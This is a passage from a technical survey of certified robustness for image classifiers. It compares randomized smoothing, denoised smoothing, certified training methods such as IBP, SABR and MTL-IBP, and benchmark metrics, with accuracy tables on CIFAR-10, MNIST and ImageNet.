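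Sun and colleagues' own method chooses σ for each image. An attacker might change that choice, so they use a second smoothed classifier to pick σ, certify a radius within which the pick stays the same, and take the smaller of the two radii. The error probabilities of the two certificates add up. They also checked the proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language. On ImageNet, the method certified 60.6% of images at a radius of 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0 and 17.0% at 2.0. It beat an earlier adaptive method at the first two radii, but a fixed σ of 0.5 did better at those radii (64.4% and 52.4%), and a fixed σ of 1 did better at 2.0. Its advantage is that a single classifier covers the whole range of radii.

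Hu and colleagues object that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses, and that reducing it takes many more noisy copies of the input. The increase seems modest under the formula for unanimous votes. Cutting the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the largest certifiable radius from 3.8σ to 3.6σ, and doubling the number of copies restores it.

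### Better proofs and better base classifiers

Li and colleagues compared smoothing methods on 500 CIFAR-10 test images, using 100,000 noisy copies for each certificate. The table gives certified accuracy at five ℓ2 radii. The first three rows use a Wide ResNet trained on noisy images and differ only in the proof. The remaining rows use a ResNet-110 with the Neyman–Pearson proof and differ in how the network was trained.

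| Proof or training method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | 34.2% | 14.8% | 6.8% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| f-divergence | 62.2% | 41.8% | 27.2% | 19.2% | 11.4% |
| Neyman–Pearson | 68.8% | 46.8% | 36.0% | 25.4% | 15.6% |
| Training on noisy images | 61.2% | 43.2% | 32.0% | 22.4% | 14.0% |
| MACER | 68.8% | 52.6% | 40.4% | 33.0% | 25.0% |
| Adversarial training | 73.0% | 57.8% | 48.2% | 37.2% | 28.2% |
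| Adversarial training with pretraining | 81.8% | 62.6% | 52.4% | 37.2% | 30.2% |

The f-divergence proof bounds the change in vote shares using a general measure of how far apart two distributions are. Its bound is tighter than the one from differential privacy but looser than the one from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. At a radius of 1, replacing the loosest proof with the tightest raised certified accuracy from 2.2% to 25.4% without making the classifier more robust. The Neyman–Pearson radius is the largest that can be proved from the vote shares alone, so no other proof based only on them can raise certified accuracy further.

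The remaining gains come from the base classifier. MACER trains it to directly enlarge the certified radius. The adversarial version attacks the smoothed classifier and trains the base classifier on the resulting images. At a radius of 1, adversarial training added almost 15 points over plain noise. With 500 test images, differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

The type of noise matters most for ℓ1 perturbations. In the same benchmark, uniform noise certified 56.6% of images at an ℓ1 radius of 1, compared with 39.6% for Laplace noise. For ℓ2 perturbations, Li and colleagues know of no noise that works significantly better than Gaussian noise.

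### The ℓ∞ barrier

Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 ball. This also certifies an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε if the ℓ2 ball contains the ℓ∞ ball's corners, where all d input values change by ε. The corners are at an ℓ2 distance of ε√d from the center, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. This conversion gives the largest ℓ∞ radii that researchers have obtained from vote shares.

An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels. Given the 3.8σ limit, σ must be at least 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on ImageNet, which is more than three times the range of a colour value.

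In Li and colleagues' benchmark, the adversarially trained smoothed network certified 65.0% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and 25.4% at 8/255. The network trained on plain noise certified 52.0% and 12.8%. The 65.0% at 2/255 is about the same as α,β-CROWN's result on Kaulen's standard convolutional network. The 25.4% at 8/255 is at least ten points below both α,β-CROWN's result and the ℓ∞-distance network's.

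Two theorems suggest that other noise would not help much. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, considered every ℓp norm with p above 2, a family that approaches ℓ∞ as p grows. If any noise distribution guarantees robustness at radius ε, then for 99% of the pixels the average squared noise must be at least proportional to

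d^(1−2/p) · ε² · (1 − g)/g²,

where g is the gap between the top two classes' scores. For ℓ∞ the first factor is simply d, so the standard deviation of the noise must grow with √d. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reached a similar conclusion for noise drawn independently from the same distribution for each pixel. Gaussian noise is then essentially the best choice as far as the dependence on d is concerned.

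Blum and colleagues conclude that in high dimensions the noise eventually swamps the image, but this depends on how much of the image is redundant. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels carry similar information. For example, averaging each 7 × 7 block of a 224 × 224 photograph gives a 32 × 32 thumbnail and divides the standard deviation of the noise by 7. It also reduces the required ℓ2 radius from 12.2 to 1.74, the CIFAR-10 figure. Higher resolution therefore need not make the ℓ∞ problem harder, although a classifier would still have to distinguish 1,000 classes using noisy thumbnails.

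Blum and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the guarantee must hold for every base classifier. A certificate that uses more information about the particular classifier can do better. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) uses the votes under a second noise distribution to rule out some of the worst-case classifiers. Li and colleagues adapted this method to ℓ∞, dividing the same 100,000 copies equally between two distributions of different widths. Certified accuracy rose from 50.7% to 60.0% on MNIST at 12/255. On CIFAR-10 at 5/255, it rose from 25.2% to 28.1% with the better of two training methods. These gains again came from the proof alone, but they are far too small to remove the barrier.

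### Removing the noise before classifying

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but an ordinary one gets tiny radii because it wasn't trained on images this noisy and its predictions vary from one noisy copy to the next. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoided retraining the classifier by placing a denoiser in front of it. The denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier, so the proof still applies. The denoiser still had to be trained for the purpose, and on CIFAR-10 the method reached 41% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, slightly less than the 43% of Cohen and colleagues.

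*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) used a diffusion model instead. Such models generate pictures by removing noise step by step, so a ready-made one is already a good denoiser. During training, the model sees mixtures

x_t = √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · e,

where x is a clean image, e is standard Gaussian noise and ᾱ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the step t increases. The model learns to estimate e. To denoise an image with noise level σ, the method picks the step at which √((1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ) is closest to σ, multiplies the noisy image by √ᾱ, asks the model for its estimate ê, and solves the equation for x. It does this once, since repeating the process over many steps would be slow and would let errors accumulate. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that additional steps also make the result more variable.

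Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, show what the single step leaves behind. Substituting ê into the equation gives the denoised image as

x + σ · (e − ê).

The denoising model's error in estimating the noise is multiplied by σ. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the original and denoised versions grew steadily with σ. At high noise levels, the model may produce a plausible picture of something else, and the classifier then votes for the wrong class.

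One remedy is to fine-tune the classifier on denoised images. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) uses the classifier's confidence to identify images the denoiser hallucinated and leaves them out of training. Hedayatnia and colleagues instead look for the hardest cases. They draw random noise, adjust it by one gradient step to increase the classifier's loss after denoising, and train on the result.

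The table below gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at four ℓ2 radii, with the best noise level for each. The last three rows come from Hedayatnia and colleagues, who used a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 87 million.

| Smoothed classifier | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 49% | 37% | – | 12% |
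| Diffusion denoiser, classifier unchanged | 62% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
| The same, fine-tuned on denoised images | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
| The same, fine-tuned on the hardest noise | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The last row is the strongest ImageNet result among these papers, but Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images. With so few, a score of 64% could easily be nine points too high or too low, and the gain at a radius of 2 is one image. Sun and colleagues scored 52.4% at a radius of 1 with an unchanged classifier of 305 million parameters, which supports the second row. Even that score is more than twice the 22.4% of the largest LipNeXt, whose certificate is deterministic.

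Denoising helps less at small radii. On CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues used a denoiser and reached a certified accuracy of 62.8% at radius 0.5 and 46.6% at radius 1.0. Adversarial training without a denoiser had reached 63.4% and 39.6% at the same radii.

Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, combine smoothing with Lipschitz bounds. They inject noise inside the network and certify a radius equal to a quarter of the margin between the top two averaged scores. On ImageNet, they report certified accuracy of 55.6% at radius 0.5 and 41.1% at radius 1.0. The certificate requires the whole network to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 2. They derive this from the same bound on each block, but two such blocks in sequence can have a constant of 4, so the per-block bound does not by itself justify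 the certificate.

### The cost of a prediction

Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image on one graphics card. *RRISE* (2026) puts the total for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images at more than 1,500 GPU-hours, which explains why most papers certify a few hundred. Diffusion denoisers add computation because every noisy copy passes through two large networks. Sun and colleagues, using a newer card and only 10,000 noisy copies, took 14.1 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with a fixed σ and 22.6 seconds with their adaptive method.

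Predicting a label without certifying it takes less computation. With 100 noisy copies of each image, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per prediction and was right on 65% of images. It abstained on 12% because the vote was too close to call, but on only 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit the abstention rule with a perturbation just inside the certified radius, which may bring the vote so close to a tie that the classifier usually abstains, even though the certificate is valid.

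Several recent methods try to avoid most of the sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that runs the network once, approximates it by a linear function around the image, and calculates how the noise would spread the class scores. The method then samples from that distribution, which takes very little time. On small devices such as a Raspberry Pi, it was up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing.

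Lin and colleagues describe the guarantee as formal, but their confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the calculated distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes. The linear approximation assumes small noise, but smoothing noise is large, so a certificate could be wrong far more often than the stated error rate.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) openly accepts a weaker guarantee. It calibrates a low-compute test to imitate the full certificate and limits how often inputs wrongly pass the test, averaged over all inputs. An individual input therefore has no guarantee of its own, even a probabilistic one.

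## Training networks so that they can be certified

Unstable neurons, a large Lipschitz constant or errors on noisy images can each prevent a verifier from certifying a network. Ordinary training is not designed to reduce these weaknesses. Certified training targets such a weakness directly, usually by including a verifier's bound in the loss.

Adversarial training is a poor substitute for certified training. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) used it to train a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The network classified 72.41% of test images correctly under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. However, MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier with multi-neuron constraints, certified none of the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds for each. Mao and colleagues record this as a certified accuracy of about 0%, but ten images are a small sample. If the verifier could certify 10%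 of all images, it would still fail on all ten about a third of the time.

Unstable neurons account for much of the difficulty of certifying a network. Mao and colleagues estimated their number by running each network on 50 randomly perturbed copies of an image and counting the neurons that changed mode. On MNIST, adversarially trained networks had fewer unstable neurons than ordinary ones, and a network trained with IBP at a radius of 0.1 had a third as many as one trained with EDAC, a strong form of adversarial training. Reducing the number of unstable neurons from 30 to 10 cuts the combinations of modes that an exact verifier may have to check from about a billion to about a thousand.

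### Two bounds on the worst-case loss

Ideally, robust training would minimise the largest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause,

L*(x, y) = max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y).

Computing this maximum is as hard as exact verification, so both kinds of training replace it with a bound. Adversarial training uses the loss at the input x_adv that an attack finds:

L_adv = L(f(x_adv), y) ≤ L*.

Certified training starts from a verifier's lower bounds on the margins. Write m(y′) for the bound on the margin between the correct class y and a wrong class y′. The usual cross-entropy loss depends only on the margins and rises as they fall, so inserting the lower bounds gives

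L_cert = log(1 + Σ exp(−m(y′))) ≥ L*,

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. The two objectives are then

adversarial: min over θ of E[L_adv],  certified: min over θ of E[L_cert].

If L_cert on an image is below log 2 (about 0.693), every m(y′) must be positive, which proves that the network is robust on that image, whereas a low L_adv does not.

The small network used earlier, f(x) = 0.6 − ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), has an exact minimum margin of 0.1 for x between −1 and 1, which gives a worst-case loss of 0.644. A weak attack that stops at x = 0.3 finds a margin of 0.3 and a loss of 0.554. IBP gives a lower bound of −0.4 on the margin, which corresponds to a loss of 0.913.

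Training can lower L_cert either by raising the true margins or by changing the network so that the bound becomes more accurate. For instance, training could turn the small network into 0.6 − 0.5·ReLU(x). The minimum margin is still 0.1, but IBP now computes it exactly because no neuron cancels the effect of another. The new function is less flexible because it can only fall, whereas the original falls and then recovers. Certified training pushes a whole network towards functions that are simple in this way, which helps explain why it reduces clean accuracy.

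### IBP and CROWN-IBP training

Gowal and colleagues introduced the standard form of IBP training. To keep training stable, they raised the radius from zero to its final value over hundreds of passes through the data. Meanwhile, they shifted weight from the ordinary loss to the certified one by minimizing κ·L_clean + (1 − κ)·L_cert and lowering κ from 1 to 0.

Shi and colleagues shortened this schedule. They chose starting weights that make the ranges grow at a constant rate from layer to layer and added a penalty that controls how many neurons are active. They also placed batch normalisation before every ReLU to rescale values using their average and spread over a batch of images. All the later IBP-based methods in CTBench use these changes.

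CROWN-IBP computes the ranges of inner neurons with IBP, then bounds the final margins with CROWN's linear bounds. This gives a tighter bound than IBP without substituting linear bounds backwards from every layer. In the original version, training gradually moves from this bound to the plain IBP bound. A later refinement bounds the loss directly instead of bounding one margin per wrong class, which makes the method feasible on Tiny ImageNet with its 200 classes.

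Both methods reduce clean accuracy substantially. In CTBench, the same seven-layer architecture classified 91.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly after ordinary training but only about 67.5% after IBP or CROWN-IBP training at 2/255.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

Later methods no longer guarantee that the training loss is an upper bound. This doesn't weaken the final certificates, because a sound verifier still checks the finished network.

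SABR first runs an attack, then applies IBP only to a small box around the input that the attack found, rather than to the whole region. In the small example, the attack finds x = 0.3, and a box from 0.1 to 0.5 around it gives a margin bound of 0.1, which happens to be the exact minimum for the whole region. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR also shrinks the range of every ReLU output towards zero.

TAPS uses IBP for the first part of the network and then attacks the second part, searching within the ranges that IBP computed. The IBP ranges are too wide, and the attack may miss the worst point within them, so the two errors partly cancel. STAPS does the same but starts from SABR's small box.

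MTL-IBP averages the two losses:

L = (1 − α)·L_adv + α·L_cert.

With α = 0.25, the weighted average of the example's losses, 0.554 and 0.913, is 0.644, which equals the true worst-case loss. CC-IBP averages the margins before computing the loss, which gives 0.633. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, describes both as expressive losses, which rise continuously from the attack's lower bound at α = 0 to the certified upper bound at α = 1.

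The best values of α can be very small. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, tried eight values between 0.0005 and 0.05 for a similar loss on Tiny ImageNet. As α fell, accuracy on clean and attacked images kept rising, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply.

A pure IBP loss may constrain the network more than certification requires, which would explain this pattern. IBP's error grows with depth, so much of the loss comes from outputs that no real perturbation can produce, and training suppresses useful weights to reduce that part of the loss. Mao and colleagues measured the effect as the ratio of the optimal range to the IBP range, using a linear approximation of the network. A ratio near 1 means that training has made the IBP bounds almost exact. At the small radii (0.1 on MNIST and 2/255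 on CIFAR-10), networks with lower ratios consistently had higher certified accuracy, and the best had ratios close to 0. The larger radii (0.3 and 8/255) showed no clear relation, and relaxing the constraint carelessly could do harm.

### Why tighter relaxations often train worse networks

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that tighter relaxations trained worse networks, even though they might be expected to avoid this excess constraint. The researchers measured each relaxation's tightness on an ordinarily trained MNIST network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. They then trained the same architecture with each relaxation and certified it at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3.

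| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP bound throughout | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The hBox relaxation tracks how stable neurons depend on the input but falls back on intervals for unstable ones. DeepZ is a zonotope method.

Training with hBox ended three points lower than training with IBP, even though hBox is provably tighter and so certifies every image that IBP certifies on any given network. The best possible network for hBox is therefore at least as good as the best for IBP, so the optimisation must be partly to blame. Jovanović and colleagues attribute such results to the discontinuity and sensitivity of the loss.

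In CROWN, discontinuities can arise from the usual rule for the slope of the lower line, which is set to 0 or 1 depending on whether more of a neuron's range lies below or above zero. For the function x + ReLU(x + c) with x between −1 and 1, the rule chooses slope 0 when c = 0 and gives a lower bound of −1, which is exact. When c = 0.001, it chooses slope 1 and the bound drops to −1.999, although the true minimum is still −1. Gradient descent uses only the gradient at the current weights, so it cannot anticipate such a jump. Jovanović and colleagues found discontinuities in CROWN, hBox and the CROWN-IBP bound.

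Discontinuity cannot explain why DeepZ had the lowest certified accuracy of all, because its lines change continuously with the neuron's range. The proposed cause is sensitivity, meaning that the bounds depend on the weights in a strongly nonlinear way, so a small training step can have an unexpected effect. Attempts to repair one property of a relaxation often damaged another.

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) argues that certified training needs a loss that combines tight bounds with a smooth surface. Mao and colleagues acknowledge such efforts but still describe IBP as the most effective relaxation for training. In their own results, however, CROWN-IBP certified about one point more than IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and two points more on Tiny ImageNet, though it did worse at 8/255.

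### What interval bounds can express

Baader and colleagues proved in 2020 that for any continuous function, some ReLU network approximates it as closely as desired and has nearly exact IBP bounds. This rules out the simplest version of the idea that IBP-certifiable networks are inherently incapable of high accuracy, which would have made poor optimisation matter less. But the theorem doesn't limit the size of the network or show that training can find it.

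Baader and others later studied whether networks could have exact bounds rather than nearly exact ones, and their results were less favourable. With IBP, no ReLU network can represent certain simple convex functions of one variable and still have exact bounds. Tighter relaxations can give exact bounds for more functions of one variable, but even the best single-neuron relaxation cannot do this for simple functions of several variables, such as the larger of two numbers.

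Relaxations can give loose bounds even for the maximum of two numbers, which is usually written with a ReLU as max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y). For x and y between 0 and 1, the maximum never exceeds 1. The triangle relaxation allows ReLU(x − y) to reach (x − y + 1)/2, so its upper bound for the whole expression is 1.5, at x = y = 1. Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives an upper bound of 2.

These results are consistent with the approximation theorem, which allows a small error and a different, possibly enormous network. They suggest that training has to find unusual networks and that a tighter single-neuron relaxation would not remove the difficulty.

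### CTBench and the size of recent gains

Published comparisons of certified training methods had mixed verifiers, time limits and training schedules, and researchers had often copied the figures for older methods from papers that tuned them less carefully. Mao and colleagues therefore implemented the main methods in one library, used the same architecture, starting weights and verifier for each, and tuned them all systematically. They increased the penalty on large weights until training and validation accuracy roughly matched. They also corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, such as changing the batch statistics between the attack and the loss.

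The table gives clean and certified accuracy at three ℓ∞ radii, in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: clean | Certified | CIFAR-10, 8/255: clean | Certified | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255: clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 88.67 | ≈0 | 78.71 | ≈0 | 46.78 | ≈0 |
| IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 | 26.77 | 19.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 57.11 | 48.25 | 32.59 | 28.44 | 22.14 |
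| SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 35.34 | 30.58 | 20.96 |
| TAPS | 74.44 | 61.27 | 49.96 | 35.25 | 28.64 | 21.58 |
| STAPS | 77.05 | 64.21 | 51.49 | 35.11 | 30.63 | 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 | 35.97 | 27.73 |

On MNIST, the six certified methods performed almost equally, certifying between 98.21% and 98.52% of images at a radius of 0.1 and between 93.64% and 93.95% at 0.3.

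Fair tuning reduced the newer methods' advantage, but by very different amounts. The next table shows the best method's lead over IBP in certified accuracy, calculated once from the original papers' figures and once from CTBench's.

| Dataset and radius | Published lead (points) | Lead in CTBench (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 | 8.42 |
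| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 | 7.91 |

The improvement is large at the small perturbation radii on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. At 8/255, years of new loss functions had barely raised certified accuracy, though MTL-IBP's clean accuracy was nearly six points higher than IBP's.

#### Sparse activations and shared mistakes

Certified networks activate few of their neurons. On MNIST, a clean image activated 43% of neurons in an ordinarily trained network and fewer in the certified ones. At a radius of 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP switched off more neurons than IBP and were more accurate, although researchers had assumed that this inactivity was harmful. At 0.3, they kept more neurons active than IBP did. None of the certified methods did so at the larger of the CIFAR-10 radii, which may be one reason for the lack of progress there.

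The six certified methods also tended to fail on the same images. On MNIST at 0.3, all six failed on 452 of the 10,000 test images and all six certified 9,180. If their failures were independent, all six would fail on practically no images and would all certify about 6,800. At 0.1, all six failed on 93 images. Many of those 93 could be ordinary misclassifications, since each network got around 100 clean images wrong. At 0.3, each network misclassified at most about 150 clean images, so ordinary errors explain no more than a third of the 452 failures.

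Mao and colleagues infer that some images are intrinsically hard to certify and suggest training on easier images first. They saw the same pattern with other architectures, datasets and verifiers. But all six methods rely on IBP to some extent, so their shared failures may partly reflect IBP's weaknesses.

### Robust teachers and better tuning

Two methods from 2026 try to transfer the accuracy of adversarially trained networks to certifiable ones. Both use distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher, here an adversarially trained network with the same architecture.

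De Palma's CC-DIST compares features, the values that enter the last layer. It penalises the largest squared distance between the teacher's features on the clean image and the student's features on any image in the perturbation ball. An attack gives a lower bound on this distance and IBP gives an upper bound, and the method mixes the two in the same way as CC-IBP.

AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, compares predicted probabilities instead:

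L = (1 − α)·KL(teacher on x ‖ student on x_adv) + α·L_cert.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.1, the student's ideal margin between them is log 8, or 2.08. An ordinary adversarial loss instead keeps falling as the margin grows. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target makes the loss smoother.

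| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: clean | Certified | CIFAR-10, 8/255: clean | Certified | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255: clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP in CTBench | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 | 35.97 | 27.73 |
| CC-DIST | 81.55 | 64.60 | 55.13 | 35.52 | 43.78 | 27.88 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 | 40.06 | 28.19 |

Clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet improves most clearly. Certified accuracy improves by less than one point in every setting, and at 8/255 both methods remain well below the 40.39% certified accuracy of SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz design related to the ℓ∞-distance networks.

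Melis and colleagues also compared the two methods using the same teacher and settings. AD-CERT reached a certified accuracy of 65.20% at 2/255, and CC-DIST reached 59.80%. Much of this difference may come from the teacher and the tuning, because the settings were chosen for AD-CERT and CC-DIST had reached 64.60% in De Palma's experiments.

The attack in the distillation loss is essential. A student trained without any certified loss to imitate its teacher only on clean images had 0.52% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with the teacher's 42.48%. Even with both the attack and the certified loss, the AD-CERT student in the main experiment was almost 20 points less accurate than its teacher on clean images and 5 points less accurate under AutoAttack at the same radius.

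Better tuning may improve certified training as much as a new loss function does. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argue that a single pair of clean and certified accuracies is a poor measure of a method, because the method's settings trade one for the other. They searched for each method's Pareto front, the set of results that no other setting improves on in both accuracies. For each method and dataset, they ran an automatic search over 300 configurations, used fast verifiers to choose among them, and certified the ones selected with α,β-CROWN.

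Older methods were much stronger than the literature suggested. At radius 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained nearly six points of clean accuracy over its best published result. The search also raised SABR's clean and certified accuracy by more than one point each at 2/255, and MTL-IBP's by about two points each on Tiny ImageNet. At 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet, only SABR and MTL-IBP are on the combined Pareto front of clean and certified accuracy for all four methods. SABR has the higher clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the higher certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods are on the front, and IBP and CROWN-IBP are best when clean accuracy is the priority. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled.

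One neglected setting was κ, the weight on the ordinary loss. Several later papers had stopped shifting gradually from the ordinary loss to the certified loss, but IBP and CROWN-IBP did better with the gradual shift, and often when the ordinary loss kept some weight until the end of training.

Many published figures for certified training are probably too high, because researchers commonly tune settings on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues did the same for comparability, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search using a separate part of the training data. For each method, the second search produced a worse front than the one tuned on the test set.

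### A network trained for one verifier and tested with another

Certified training usually prepares a network for one kind of proof, and Li and colleagues found that such networks tend to score badly under other kinds of verifier. Linear bounds often fail on networks trained for smoothing. Networks trained for linear bounds are often inaccurate when smoothed, because they were not trained on noisy images. The margin-enlarging losses for Lipschitz networks are similarly specialised, since they help only when the Lipschitz constant is small.

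Mismatches also occur between closely related methods. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) tested a linear-programming verifier on two small MNIST networks. The verifier certified 88% of images on the network trained for linear programming and 42% on the one trained for semidefinite programming. The second network could be less robust, but we can't tell from the linear-programming score alone. Comparing training methods with a single verifier may therefore measure how well each method suits that verifier.

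Complete verifiers reduce this problem, but only on networks they can finish verifying. Li and colleagues report that some complete verifiers can certify small adversarially trained networks, and they consider faster complete verification a promising way to assess networks fairly. But even complete verifiers benefit from suitable training. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) reports that α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on two MNIST networks trained with linear bounds at a radius of 0.1 and tested at 0.15. A verifier based on second-order cone programming, a kind of convex optimisation more general than linear programming, completed the same tests.

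The mixed losses have made certification depend more on slow verifiers. The best networks at small radii have very loose IBP bounds, so IBP alone should prove little about them even though they were partly trained with it. Verifying the MTL-IBP finalists on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took Kaulen and colleagues 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and left the Pareto front unchanged. They recommend designing future training methods to produce networks that are quick to verify, rather than to gain the few extra images that a longer time limit can certify.

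## Metrics, benchmarks and leaderboards

A robustness figure depends on how researchers calculate it as well as on how robust the network is. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes. There is some reason to agree, since each of the usual metrics can rank two networks or two verifiers in a misleading order.

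### Certified accuracy and its curve over radii

Li and colleagues include misclassified inputs and inputs on which the verifier timed out in the denominator of certified accuracy. On the smallest adversarially trained network (50 neurons) in their CIFAR-10 benchmark, certified accuracy varied with the verifier, from 0% with IBP to 9% with CROWN-IBP, 15% with CROWN and 19% with two complete verifiers.

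A classifier's result at one radius can also be a poor guide to its results at others. The table shows two smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers from Li and colleagues' experiments, both certified at ℓ∞ radii with the Neyman–Pearson proof. One was trained only on noisy images, and the other also had consistency training, which rewards a network for giving the same answer to different noisy copies of an image.

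| Training | Clean | 0.5/255 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | 65.6% | 52.0% | 45.3% | 36.3% | 18.1% | 6.1% |
| With consistency | 52.6% | 47.1% | 45.5% | 40.6% | 30.5% | 20.3% |

The first classifier leads the second by five points at a radius of 0.5/255, ties with it at 1/255, and certifies less than a third as many images at 6/255. A paper that reported results at only one radius could make either classifier look better.

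Plotting certified accuracy against radius avoids this problem. Smoothing and Lipschitz methods give the whole curve in one pass through the test set, but other verifiers need a new run for each radius, so papers on certified training usually report only one or two.

### Average certified radius

Papers on smoothing often reduce the certified accuracy curve to one number, the average certified radius. Each test input contributes its certified radius, or zero if the classifier mislabels it or abstains. The average equals the area under the curve.

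In an average certified radius, large radii on a few inputs can offset failures on the rest. A classifier that certifies every image to a radius of exactly 0.5 has the same average as one that certifies a quarter of the images to a radius of 2 and misclassifies the others, which count as zero.

A classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label gets an even higher average certified radius. It is right on 10% of the images, and its predictions on noisy copies always agree, so with 100,000 copies each of those images gets a radius of 3.8σ. Misclassified images count as zero, so the average is 0.38σ, which grows without limit as σ does. At σ = 10 the average is 3.8, although certified accuracy is never above 10%.

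Sun, Mao and colleagues made this criticism in 2024, in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*. They also showed that the average rises far more with progress on easy inputs than with progress on hard ones. An image's certified radius is σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A), where p_A is its vote share. Raising an easy image's share from 99% to 99.9% therefore adds 0.76σ, while raising a borderline image's share from 50% to 60% adds 0.25σ, although only the second change turns an uncertified image into a certified one. Sun and colleagues then reached the best published averages with a training method that discards hard images.

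### Verification time and instances solved

Average verification time over solved problems favours tools that give up early on hard ones. Suppose tool A solves 50 easy problems in one second each, and tool B solves the same 50 equally fast and another 30 in a minute each. A averages 1 second and B averages 23, although B is the better tool. Counting unsolved problems at the full time limit makes the average depend on that limit. A cactus plot is more informative because it shows how many problems a tool solves within each amount of time.

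The share of instances solved does not measure how robust the networks are, because a verifier can solve an instance either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. In the 2026 VNN-COMP, α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the instances in a benchmark on traffic-sign recognition. All 36 of its answers were counterexamples, and no tool proved any property in that benchmark.

### Choices that move the numbers

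Researchers mostly report a few customary radii. Li and colleagues' leaderboard uses these:

| Dataset | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.5, 1.58 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255, 8/255 | 36/255, 0.25 | 1, 2 |
| ImageNet | 1/255 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

Of the two ℓ2 radii used for CIFAR-10, papers on deterministic certificates mostly report 36/255, or 0.14, and papers on smoothing report 0.25. In the printed leaderboard, the top result at 36/255 is 65.6%, and all five results listed at 0.25 are higher. A certificate at 0.25 also covers every smaller radius, so all five classifiers would beat the leader at 36/255. They are missing from that list only because their papers reported a different radius.

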